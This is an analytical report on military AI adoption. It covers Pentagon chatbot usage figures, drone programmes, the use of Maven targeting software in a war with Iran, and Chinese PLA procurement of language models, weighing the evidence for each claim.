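GenAI.mil gained users fastest at the start. On 2 February 2026, 55 days after the launch, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that it had 1.1 million unique users, an average of 20,000 new users a day (*5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*). By 2 July the total was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), so the average since February had dropped to about 4,000 new users a day. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,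 2026) reported on 1 September that the department's count was still 1.7 million.

The steep start fits both an order to log in and Michael's explanation that staff had been waiting for tools they knew from home. The slowdown suggests that by the summer most people willing to try the platform had done so, and that more than a million had not.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 80,000 | People using generative AI through earlier tools |
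| 2 February 2026 | 1.1 million | Unique users since the launch |
| May 2026 | 1.3 million | "Users", with no definition |
| 12 June 2026 | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day", according to Michael |
| Mid-2026 | Over 1.6 million | Staff who had used the platform in its first six months |
| 2 July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | "Users", with no definition |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | Staff who had ever used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day |
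| 24 September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

Most of these figures appear to be running totals of everyone who has logged in, which can only rise, even if people try the platform once and never return. Michael's daily figure falls between the totals for May and July, so it was probably a running total too. The Next Web repeated it as "1.5 million daily users", which is roughly three times the number of frequent users that Mazol gave in September.

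Graham's weekly figure of more than 2 million is harder to reconcile with Mazol's total. ChatGPT and Grok had arrived three weeks earlier, so use may have surged in September, and Mazol may have been quoting an old total. Such a surge would be the best evidence so far that familiar products attract users without a new order. But the two officials may have counted differently, for instance if one counted the same person again for each tool they visited.

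### The baseline of 80,000

Accounts of GenAI.mil's growth usually start from 80,000 users, but officials give different dates for that number. Michael said in June that there were 80,000 AI users in December 2025. Mazol dated the figure to the beginning of Trump's second term, in January 2025 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Mazol also said that these users had been using "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere.

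The best known of those was NIPRGPT, which the laboratory built for the Pentagon's unclassified network. The Army had CamoGPT and also used Ask Sage, which gives access to models from several companies. Each service had its own rules for these tools, and disagreements over data ownership and purchasing slowed them down. Another chatbot, SIPRGPT, was for classified work.

If Mazol's date is right, 80,000 is probably too low for December 2025. The CDAO was already offering commercial models to the combatant commands and the Joint Staff by July of that year, so more people had presumably started using AI by December. The figure also seems to leave out staff who used public chatbots for office work. Several people told DefenseScoop that they or their colleagues had done this. GenAI.mil gave these staff an approved network for work they were already doing with AI.

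This weakens the claim that use grew almost twentyfold in six months, but it does not change the overall picture much. Even if the true number just before the launch was 400,000, five times the official figure, the total of 1.7 million would still be more than four times as high.

Some of the later growth came from closing down the alternatives. By early February 2026, every military branch except the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, had made GenAI.mil its preferred platform. The Air Force was retiring NIPRGPT, so its users had to move. The Navy called GenAI.mil its "mandated platform". The Army switched but let staff keep using its older tools. If the Pentagon published figures for each service, comparing the Army with the Air Force would help show how many people choose GenAI.mil when they have another option.

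### How much work it does

In May 2026 the Pentagon reported that 1.3 million users had typed 57 million prompts (questions or instructions) into the chatbot, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user in a little over five months, or roughly two a week for someone who joined at launch.

These numbers can be used to check the claims about daily use. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have reached 57 million prompts in 38 days, so Michael's claim cannot describe a typical day before late May. Mazol's half a million is more plausible. If half a million people had each sent one prompt on each of the roughly 110 working days between the launch and late May, they would have sent 55 million. That would leave almost none for the other 800,000 users, so either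 there were fewer frequent users in May than in September, or many frequent users sent only about one prompt a day.

Prompt counts are a poor measure of how useful the answers were. An officer might need one prompt to summarise a folder of reports and ten to fix an email. Still, an average of two prompts a week suggests that most people who had logged in were not using the chatbot for much of their work.

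Officials also point to the AI agents that staff have built. On GenAI.mil, an agent is a version of the chatbot that an employee has set up for a particular task, and it can be simple. The Pentagon counted 100,000 agents in April 2026, and the CDAO claimed "hundreds of thousands" in a notice around the middle of the year. Neither figure shows how many are still in use, because the totals include any agent that an employee built to try the feature and then abandoned. In September Stanley said that the department was considering how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping the work they do, which suggests that it had not yet redesigned much of its work around them.

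The evidence on time savings is thin. Michael said that AI could help draft in five hours an annual report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He gave this as an example and did not mention a measurement, and it is unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft. The CDAO said that users had cut many tasks "from months to days", without naming any. Both claims come from offices responsible for the platform.

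Training has not kept up with access. The War Department promised free training to all employees in its launch announcement, but nine days later DefenseScoop's sources said they had seen no formal training and no comprehensive guide. The sessions may have existed without these users hearing about them. Michael said that by June 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list. That is about 3 per cent of the 1.5 million users he claimed, so most people were teaching themselves.

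### What users thought of it

The most detailed account of early use, official or otherwise, is DefenseScoop's article of 18 December 2025. Its reporters spoke to current and former defence personnel, from junior soldiers to senior officials, most of whom asked for anonymity. They were not a representative sample, and the platform had been available for only nine days.

They mostly used the chatbot for paperwork, including award nominations, emails, performance reviews and written orders. An infantry corporal used it to write his company's standard procedures and said it covered points he had not thought of. He gave it an outline and precise instructions, and warned that others should check whatever it produced. A military reservist had it draft 60-day training plans. The results were acceptable but lacked the terms used in military doctrine and contained some "AI slop", or generic filler.

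A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the department-wide chatbot until someone explained which tasks it was for. He had received an email telling him to use it but no training, and he said other troops he knew were also wary. His refusal shows that Hegseth's order could not easily make people trust the chatbot, even if it could put the chatbot on every desktop.

People who knew the older tools disagreed about whether GenAI.mil was better. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the military had received, if not the best. Another defence official said that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Air Force was about to shut down. NIPRGPT's founder, Collen Roller, welcomed the new platform in GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale* and hoped it would make powerful commercial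 models easier to use. If the critics were right, some Air Force staff lost useful features when they moved, even though their move added to GenAI.mil's user counts.

The sharpest disagreement was about accuracy. Gemini uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up documents before it answers. Users of the older military tools, or their units, chose those documents, but on GenAI.mil Gemini also draws on the web unless the user switches this off. The War Department says that checking answers against Google Search "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented facts. The defence official who defended the older tools called the same feature "catastrophic for accuracy in any context", and said the average user would not know there was a setting to change.

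That may be too sweeping, because the effect of web results could depend on the task. They probably help someone who wants to know when a law passed, but they could mislead someone writing a maintenance order that must follow a particular manual. Testing would show how often each happens, but the official announcements give no error rate for either kind of work. In June, The Next Web noted that the Pentagon had not yet publicly answered the question of how good the output was.

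Without those figures, the time savings are also uncertain. If staff have to spend 50 hours checking the congressional report that Michael described, the total is 55 hours instead of five, which is still much less than 200. If they skip the checking, the report takes five hours, but the Pentagon may send Congress unnoticed mistakes. Michael compared the risks to those of a web browser and said the platform was for the average employee, not for troops in combat. That makes most errors less dangerous, though some of the people DefenseScoop interviewed were already asking whether soldiers should use it for safety assessments at rifle ranges or weather forecasts for drone flights.

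## Targeting software and drones: what a China deadline and a real war each changed

Drones and targeting software are much harder to deploy than an office chatbot, and their failures can kill people. The Pentagon set a deadline for drones, which it justified by citing China, but they arrived late and in small numbers. In a war with Iran, by contrast, American forces used targeting software to strike thousands of targets within days. But developers had been working on the software for about nine years by then, so the war may have had little to do with how soon it was ready.

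### Replicator's deadline

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator programme in August 2023. She said that China's main military advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people, and that the United States would counter it with large numbers of cheap autonomous systems. The Pentagon promised "multiple thousands" of them within 18 to 24 months. Few other American programmes offer such a direct test of whether rivalry speeds up deployment, because Hicks named the rival, the deadline and the rough quantity in advance.

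By August 2025 the Pentagon had delivered only hundreds of drones, less than half of 2,000, the lowest number that would meet the target of "multiple thousands". Steckler reports that most were Switchblades, which circle an area and then dive into a target. Each Switchblade cost roughly $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Price alone does not explain the shortfall, since 2,000 Switchblades would have cost about $200 million, a tiny share of the defence budget.

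Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major reason. Hicks had decided against a separate budget line because she wanted to deliver the drones faster and avoid "new bureaucracy". That left the money with the military services, which insisted on using their existing contracts instead of quicker methods. A committee of the services chose the drones, and Steckler suggests that some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. He also blames weak American drone manufacturing.

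The Pentagon fielded the Switchblade quickly by its own standards. But the drone already existed, and it had struggled in Ukraine because early testing had not prepared it for heavy jamming. Units also received their new drones without new guidance on how to fight with them. A deadline can push buyers towards whatever is already in production, and that may have happened here. Nobody knows how many Switchblades the services would have bought without the China deadline, so nobody can say how much time it saved.

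The Pentagon has since made larger plans. In 2025 it moved Replicator's work to a drone office, for which it later requested $54.6 billion. It also runs Drone Dominance, a competition for more than $1 billion in contracts. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company working with the British firm Skycutter, won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The Army has launched SkyFoundry, a project to "produce and procure millions of drones" within two to three years. The Pentagon may avoid repeating some of Replicator's management problems because it has replaced its divided buying offices with executives who each control a whole group of related weapons.

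### LUCAS, a faster drone

American forces flew the LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System) attack drone in combat against Iran less than a year after SpektreWorks won the contract for it in the summer of 2025. The contract came through a programme the Pentagon set up in 2022 to get new technology into use faster.

The war probably did little to shorten that time. Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, announced in December 2025 that it had formed a LUCAS squadron there, almost three months before the fighting began. There is also little sign that rivalry with China shortened it. SpektreWorks copied Iran's Shahed drone, which Russia had used in large numbers against Ukraine, so its engineers started with a design already tested in other countries' wars.

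LUCAS was also a smaller program than Replicator. Its $30 million contract would buy 2,000 drones only if each cost $15,000 or less, about a seventh of a Switchblade's price. Steckler says it is unclear how many drones SpektreWorks can build. LUCAS therefore does not show that the Pentagon could have delivered thousands of drones by Replicator's deadline.

### Maven before the war

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because it wanted software that could sort through drone footage from the Middle East and pick out places where militants might be hiding, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The project had no obvious connection to China at the time. Analysts had more video than they could watch, and Cameron Stanley, who led the project for part of the early 2020s, later explained that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours get tired and miss things.

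In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In 2022 the Pentagon began to divide the project between the CDAO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images. That October an official said Congress was obstructing the transition, as Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*.

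Palantir's Maven Smart System recognises objects and puts satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map. When an operator clicks on an object, the system records it as a detection, passes it into a workflow, and then suggests which unit and which weapon could strike it. An officer chooses between the options. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that the software has cut the time between spotting a target and being able to fire at it from hours to minutes or less.

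The Pentagon signed a five-year contract for Maven in May 2024, with a ceiling of $480 million. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract would extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands. Late that year Maven's developers added Claude. Commanders could then ask for lists of a certain type of target, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion because it expected more demand.

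By March 2026, every combatant command used Maven, according to *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* (Manson, 2026). There are 11 commands, so the number using Maven had more than doubled in less than two years. A few may have joined in the first weeks of the war, but Maven had clearly spread widely by then. It is less clear how much each command could do with it. In August 2026, a Pentagon official did not say whether all of them had the latest technology, according to *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

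### The deadline for a permanent programme

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has formal management and its own continuing budget line, so officials do not have to find money for it each year. NGA's share of the project already had this status, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). The Pentagon also requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to give more people access to Maven.

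Feinberg's memo contained almost two dozen instructions, including moving responsibility for running the system from NGA to the CDAO and transferring all Maven contracts to an existing Army agreement. The timing suggests the war prompted the order, but a memo this detailed may have been in preparation before the first strikes. Feinberg wrote that the change would bring stable funding, rigorous testing and clearer accountability. Neither DefenseScoop nor Manson reports that he mentioned China.

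The Pentagon has not said publicly whether it met the deadline. Feinberg had allowed the department's research and engineering office to change the timetable if any step would harm service to troops. In August, less than two months before the deadline, an official said the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options". On 24 November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still described the change as ordered by leaders rather than completed.

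It was also unclear by then who ran Maven. The CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered federal agencies in September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Pentagon spokespeople would not name Maven's director, and an anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment had become public in August, no longer held the job. The transition was probably late or incomplete, but a budget document listing Maven as a program of record would settle the question.

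### Targets in Iran

Since the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, officials have given several figures for the speed of American targeting, but these figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Average per day | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 a day | Targets that staff could process before image recognition | Fewer than 100 | An NGA official |
| 1,000 a day | Targets that staff could process with image recognition | 1,000 | An NGA official |
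| 5,000 a day | Targets that staff could process after Claude was added | 5,000 | An NGA official |
| Over 2,000 in four days | Targets struck at the start of the war | About 500 | Stanley, in a court statement |
| Over 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | About 340 | The White House |

Steckler took the NGA official's figures from an excerpt of Manson's book about Project Maven. NGA helped run the project, so the official was not neutral. It is also unclear what counts as processing a target. Because Claude was added to Maven more than a year before the war, the jump to 5,000 may be unrelated to the fighting.

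American forces struck about 340 targets a day, roughly 7 per cent of the number that staff could supposedly process. With image recognition alone, staff could supposedly have processed 1,000 a day, almost three times the number struck. Claude may therefore have saved staff time without adding much to the number of strikes. That depends on how many possible targets staff examined for each one struck. If forces struck one in ten, staff would have had to process 3,400 a day, and the extra speed would have mattered a great deal.

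The older rate of fewer than 100 targets a day would have been too slow, since staff would have processed fewer than 3,800 in 38 days. Military planners had probably prepared long lists of Iranian targets in peacetime, which would explain some of the difference, but it is hard to see how they could have kept up the actual pace that long without some automation.

The supply of weapons may have limited the military more than the speed of finding targets. Harper reports that Stanley, after praising the 13,000 strikes, asked whether the military had the supply chains for a conflict lasting months or years. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, the war also showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations around its stock of munitions over the following 90 days.

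The number of strikes also gives little information about what they hit. In its April count, the White House listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, which leaves about 8,000 in other categories. It said all were legitimate military targets, but Klare notes that the *New York Times* and other news organisations reported the destruction of civilian buildings.

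### Credit for the opening strikes

Officials have not explained how much any particular language model contributed. Manson reported in March that American forces were widely using Maven, with Claude built in, against Iran. Three months later, Stanley credited a different product for the opening strikes, describing the 2,000 targets as a testament to the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", a government version of xAI's chatbot. C4ISRNet's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) notes that he did not say how troops had used the model.

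Stanley was writing in support of xAI in a lawsuit brought by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The suit alleged that xAI had installed gas turbines to power its data centres without the required permits. Stanley argued that if the case held back Grok's development, the Pentagon would find it harder to "keep pace with adversaries". Because he was citing the need to compete with adversaries to defend a power plant, his account of Grok's importance needs support from someone with less reason to exaggerate it. By then the Pentagon had also fallen out with Anthropic, so Pentagon officials had little reason to praise Claude.

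If Stanley was right that troops used Grok in those first four days, Maven's users had it within about 230 days of xAI's contract. Grok reached staff on GenAI.mil another six months later. This suggests the Pentagon can sometimes get a model to intelligence and operations staff sooner than to office workers, even though the first group handles more sensitive data. The war cannot have caused the earlier access, because Grok must have been in place when the fighting started or within days.

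Stanley also told the court that Maven's users processed nearly two billion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) a day on the top-secret network. He said that was equivalent to up to six million pages. This is good evidence that people were using language models heavily for classified work, but it does not show whether the results were right.

### The school in Minab

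On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. American officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Klare, the building had once been part of a military base but had long since become a school, and a preliminary Central Command assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show the change.

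AI's role is disputed. In Klare's account of that assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised, but he also says it is unclear whether AI played a part. Officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

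An outdated map and too much reliance on AI could both have contributed to the targeting of the school in Minab. Software that works correctly can still list the wrong building if its data is old, and officers who review hundreds of targets a day have less time to notice. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, warns that human approval could become a formality because people tend to trust a machine's output. To judge whether that happened in Minab, outsiders would need to know how the school got onto the target list, who reviewed it and for how long.

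### Whether the fighting sped up adoption

Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. This is the best evidence that war sped up adoption, but the number was already growing fast. If Maven had 10,000 users in May 2024, a generous estimate for a contract meant to extend it to "thousands", the total grew fivefold in the 20 months before January 2026, doubling about every nine months. During the war it doubled again in about eight months. On this rough estimate, the war brought in many more users each month but hardly changed the growth rate.

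Maven's appeal to users may also have helped it grow. Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the study of the Chinese military's requests for AI, told DefenseScoop that Maven was growing because "people like it". Mazol, who credited the war for the growth, also said people wanted to sign up once they saw what the software could do.

The Marine Corps provides a more precise test because the dates of its access are public. In *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, the service said that a Maven licence finalised on 15 August 2025 gave access to "all Marines", but the licence covered only certain commands, and only on a network for secret information. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that a new agreement opened Maven to all commands, including the reserves, on any network they may use. It took effect on 1 October 2026,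 412 days after the first licence was finalised and 215 days after the war began.

Even in wartime, the Marines waited seven months for the broad access that their service had announced the previous summer. The wait might have been longer without the war, but Pentagon, Palantir and Marine Corps spokespeople did not immediately answer questions about what had prompted the expansion, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Use was still limited in the summer of 2026, when about 5,500 Marines used Maven in a month, roughly 3 per cent of the approximately 170,000 on active duty, though many of them have no need for it.

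Stanley said that new purchasing methods had cut the time to choose a supplier from months to less than ten days, but that the whole process, from inviting proposals to authorising software for the network, could still take 18 months. He was speaking more than six months into the war, which had evidently not removed one of the slowest steps for new products. Maven avoided much of that wait because it was already on the classified networks when the fighting began.

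Some units seem to have come to rely on the software. The Marines replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and that commanders who used to wait hours for satellite images now received them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. He said the organisations that gained most from AI were changing how they operated, not just automating what they already did.

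Steckler is less impressed, concluding that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes but neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights. He sees a similar mistake in Vietnam, where the enormous number of bombs dropped was a poor measure of success. The lack of strategic success is weak evidence against Maven, because even perfect targeting cannot win a war if bombing cannot achieve its aims. His point about how America fights is more relevant to adoption. Most of the changes Stanley describes make existing tasks faster, and Steckler notes that using Maven in the war depended on decisions in central headquarters. Getting thousands of smaller units to reorganise their tactics and training around AI would be much harder.

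Fighting therefore probably did more than rivalry with China to get people using Maven, but there is little evidence that the fighting sped up the software's development or deployment. Rivalry may have helped fund the earlier work. Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead a war against China, was one of the five commands in the 2024 contract. But the contract also included Central Command and European Command, which had conflicts in their own regions. Maven's first users were analysts looking for militants in the Middle East.

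## What the Chinese military has requested, bought and put into use

The PLA wants software that does much of what Maven does for American commanders. In 2023 and 2024 its units asked suppliers for programs that combine satellite images, radar signals and video, pick out ships and vehicles, and help officers decide how to respond. Much less is public about what the suppliers delivered, and almost nothing is public about how many people in the PLA use the software.

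### What the PLA asked for

The fullest record of these requests is the February 2026 study by Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used keyword searches and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to select more than 9,000 documents about AI from a larger collection of PLA procurement documents. They translated the documents with the same model, then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese for the requests they analysed.

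The 9,000 documents include any request that supported the development or deployment of AI, so computer hardware, data collection and virtual-reality equipment could all qualify. Some documents announce only that a unit intends to buy something, and the same unit may have published another notice when it invited bids. The number of documents is therefore not a count of AI systems. The researchers also left out medical systems, one of the more ordinary military uses of AI.

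Most requests for targeting software were for finding, identifying and tracking objects, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. PLA units wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, help torpedoes home in on their targets and calculate satellite orbits. One unit wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for systems to make deepfakes (false video or audio of real people), including portable systems for use in Tibet.

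Many requests were more mundane. Several units wanted better forecasts of waves and fog. One asked for more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses for a single security system.

Probasco and colleagues noticed a persistent focus in the PLA's requests on countering American strengths, especially at sea and in space, so rivalry seems to affect what the PLA asks for. It is hard to say how much because they do not give counts by task. Their "many requests" for ways to find undersea targets could be 50 or 500. They also could not tell whether any request led to a working system that the PLA adopted.

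### Who won the contracts

Contract award notices show which suppliers won the work the military requested. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies still led AI-related military procurement, but that newer private suppliers played a substantial role. Close to three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won contracts in the CSET data came from outside the traditional defence industry and reported no state ownership. From this and similar findings, the policy analyst Charles Sun concludes in QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) that private firms do "most of the delivering". But a count of winners does not show who won the most contracts or the most money, or what any of them delivered.

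One of those private firms is Shanxi 100 Trust, which has 266 employees and is based in a coal-mining region of northern China. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, reports that the firm won one of the PLA's biggest contracts for tools that use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its defence contracts for AI hardware are worth tens of millions of yuan, or at least a few million dollars. That is a small sum for an armed force, but more than the Pentagon initially committed to any of its four frontier AI developers in 2025.

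In February 2026 the PLA banned 100 Trust from all military procurement for a year because it submitted falsified documents in a bid. Sun sees the case as a sign that demand for military AI has exceeded what suppliers can prove they can deliver. It is only one case, and it also suggests that PLA buyers check at least some bids. The ban is a reason to doubt that every contract produced a working system, though it does not mean that the company's earlier systems failed.

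100 Trust was also eligible to work on classified projects, but that clearance covers the company, not any particular program. It is unknown how long the PLA takes to authorize software for its networks.

### DeepSeek and its competitors

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a military unit can download a model and run it on its own computers. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and in March a PLA unit in Anhui province requested a cyber range, a training environment for computer attack and defence, that could work with "DeepSeek and other large models". McFaul and Bresnick cite this notice, among many others, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The timing fits the view that the pace of military adoption depends on commercial products, because the rivalry was already years old when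 a capable Chinese model became available for free.

Cheung and Lau found explicit requests for tools built on DeepSeek's models in dozens of notices from the six months to October 2025. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen notices from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival family of models from Alibaba. Sun says the Jamestown study covers hundreds of DeepSeek tenders, which is probably a mistake.

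These numbers are small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement platform publishes each day. That is some 4.5 million in six months, so even 100 DeepSeek notices would be one in 45,000. But the notices could understate how much the PLA uses DeepSeek, since a unit that already has suitable computers can download a model without buying anything.

More recent notices name a wider range of models. In November 2026, two US House committees published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the procurement records the committees cited. The table combines these records with two notices from McFaul and Bresnick.

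| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model for a military office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Help with writing software and building AI agents on an internal network |
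| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range |

The PLA requested "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in both cyber range notices, so they may concern the same project. If so, the PLA was still trying to buy the system 16 months after the first notice, a long time given that it often gives suppliers three to six months. The phrases could also be standard wording that different units copy.

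The medical notice is a request for software that would run on local computers. It is the closest this record comes to showing language models in military hospitals, but it does not establish that doctors have the software. The House committees also did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

McFaul and Bresnick write in places that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models. They also acknowledge that public procurement documents do not allow comprehensive claims about adoption, and their evidence fits this more cautious statement better. In April 2026 they announced a fuller CSET study of the PLA's language-model purchases, but the study was not among the reports CSET listed for September.

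Apart from procurement, the House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The bureau could have downloaded that model without visiting the company. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but they did not report what the visitors discussed.

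### How close the evidence comes to use

Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 report on Chinese military intelligence, concluded that the PLA had designed ways to use generative AI in intelligence work and had "very likely" adapted Chinese and foreign models for it, but had only "likely" bought such tools. The tools could reportedly analyse data, answer questions and write intelligence products.

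Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The papers and patents are good evidence of what laboratories were working on, but not of what military units received.

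The evidence of use is better at a weapons designer. Cheung and Lau report that a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop two of China's fighter jets, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. But the institute belongs to a state-owned manufacturer, and its engineers can use a chatbot for research without changing how the PLA fights. Cheung and Lau also say that some trials of systems built on DeepSeek and other models had begun, which would put these tools past the contract stage but not yet at the access stage.

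According to CW Pakistan, a team led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, reported in March 2026 that it had built a tool that uses language models to show commanders the most important battlefield information. The team said it had embedded the tool in a command platform capable of supporting a battalion. This is the developers' account of their own work. If it is accurate, the tool was past the laboratory stage, though the platform may not have been delivered to a battalion.

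China: Technosphere's newsletter article *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes a military language model that launched in 2023 and that PLA units already use for work such as planning and intelligence analysis. If they began soon after the launch, some Chinese units had such a model about two years before GenAI.mil opened. But "PLA units" could mean two test brigades or most of the force. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said in April 2026 that the Chinese military was already using AI to increase its combat power. Paparo presumably sees classified intelligence, but he also has a reason to stress the threat because he needs money to deter China.

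Drones and other autonomous vehicles, including combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, were the focus of China's military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade does not show how well such vehicles steer themselves or how many units have them.

The table shows how far each source reaches along the six steps from public statement to reliance.

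| Source | Evidence | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | Requests from 2023 and 2024 | Public statement |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Requests from the three years to 2026 | Public statement |
| Taipei Times | Tenders that indicate DeepSeek or Qwen | Public statement |
| IANS | Notices cited by House committees | Public statement |
| CSET | Contract awards | Contract |
| Recorded Future | Analysts' judgement | Contract, probably |
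| Cheung and Lau | Contract awards and reports of trials | Contract, with some trials |
| CW Pakistan | A paper by the developers | Access, if the developers are right |
| China: Technosphere | A newsletter's account of one model | Regular use, on an unknown scale |
| The Washington Times | An American admiral's statement | Regular use, on an unknown scale |

The sources that make the strongest claims about the Chinese military's use of AI are also the hardest to check. None of them documents a security authorization for a particular system or a unit that has reorganised its work around one.

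Sun cites researchers at Xi'an Technological University who reported that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They estimated that military planners would need 48 hours. That is about 17 seconds per scenario, so unless a large team shared the work, the researchers were not comparing their system with careful planning.

### What PLA authors doubt

Chinese military writers have published doubts about AI for years. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which PLA officers and other defence experts discuss the obstacles to developing and deploying AI. More recent writers worry particularly about errors made by language models.

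In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences and two Beijing universities wrote that large language models invented facts too often for direct use in analysing open-source military intelligence. They tried to fix this by training LLaMA, a model from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and called the result ChatBIT. It beat Vicuna, another model of the same size, on every measure they used. But those measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so a chatbot could score well and still get facts wrong, such as the number of ships.

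PLA researchers who support DeepSeek like that it needs relatively little computing power and can run on Chinese chips. Others have found problems with it, according to Cheung and Lau. Experts at a PLA artillery academy considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles. They thought V3 would suit such vehicles better, but it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. (The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the experts may have had a smaller variant in mind.) Defence institutes also reported that response times varied, results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and the tests were too small for firm conclusions.

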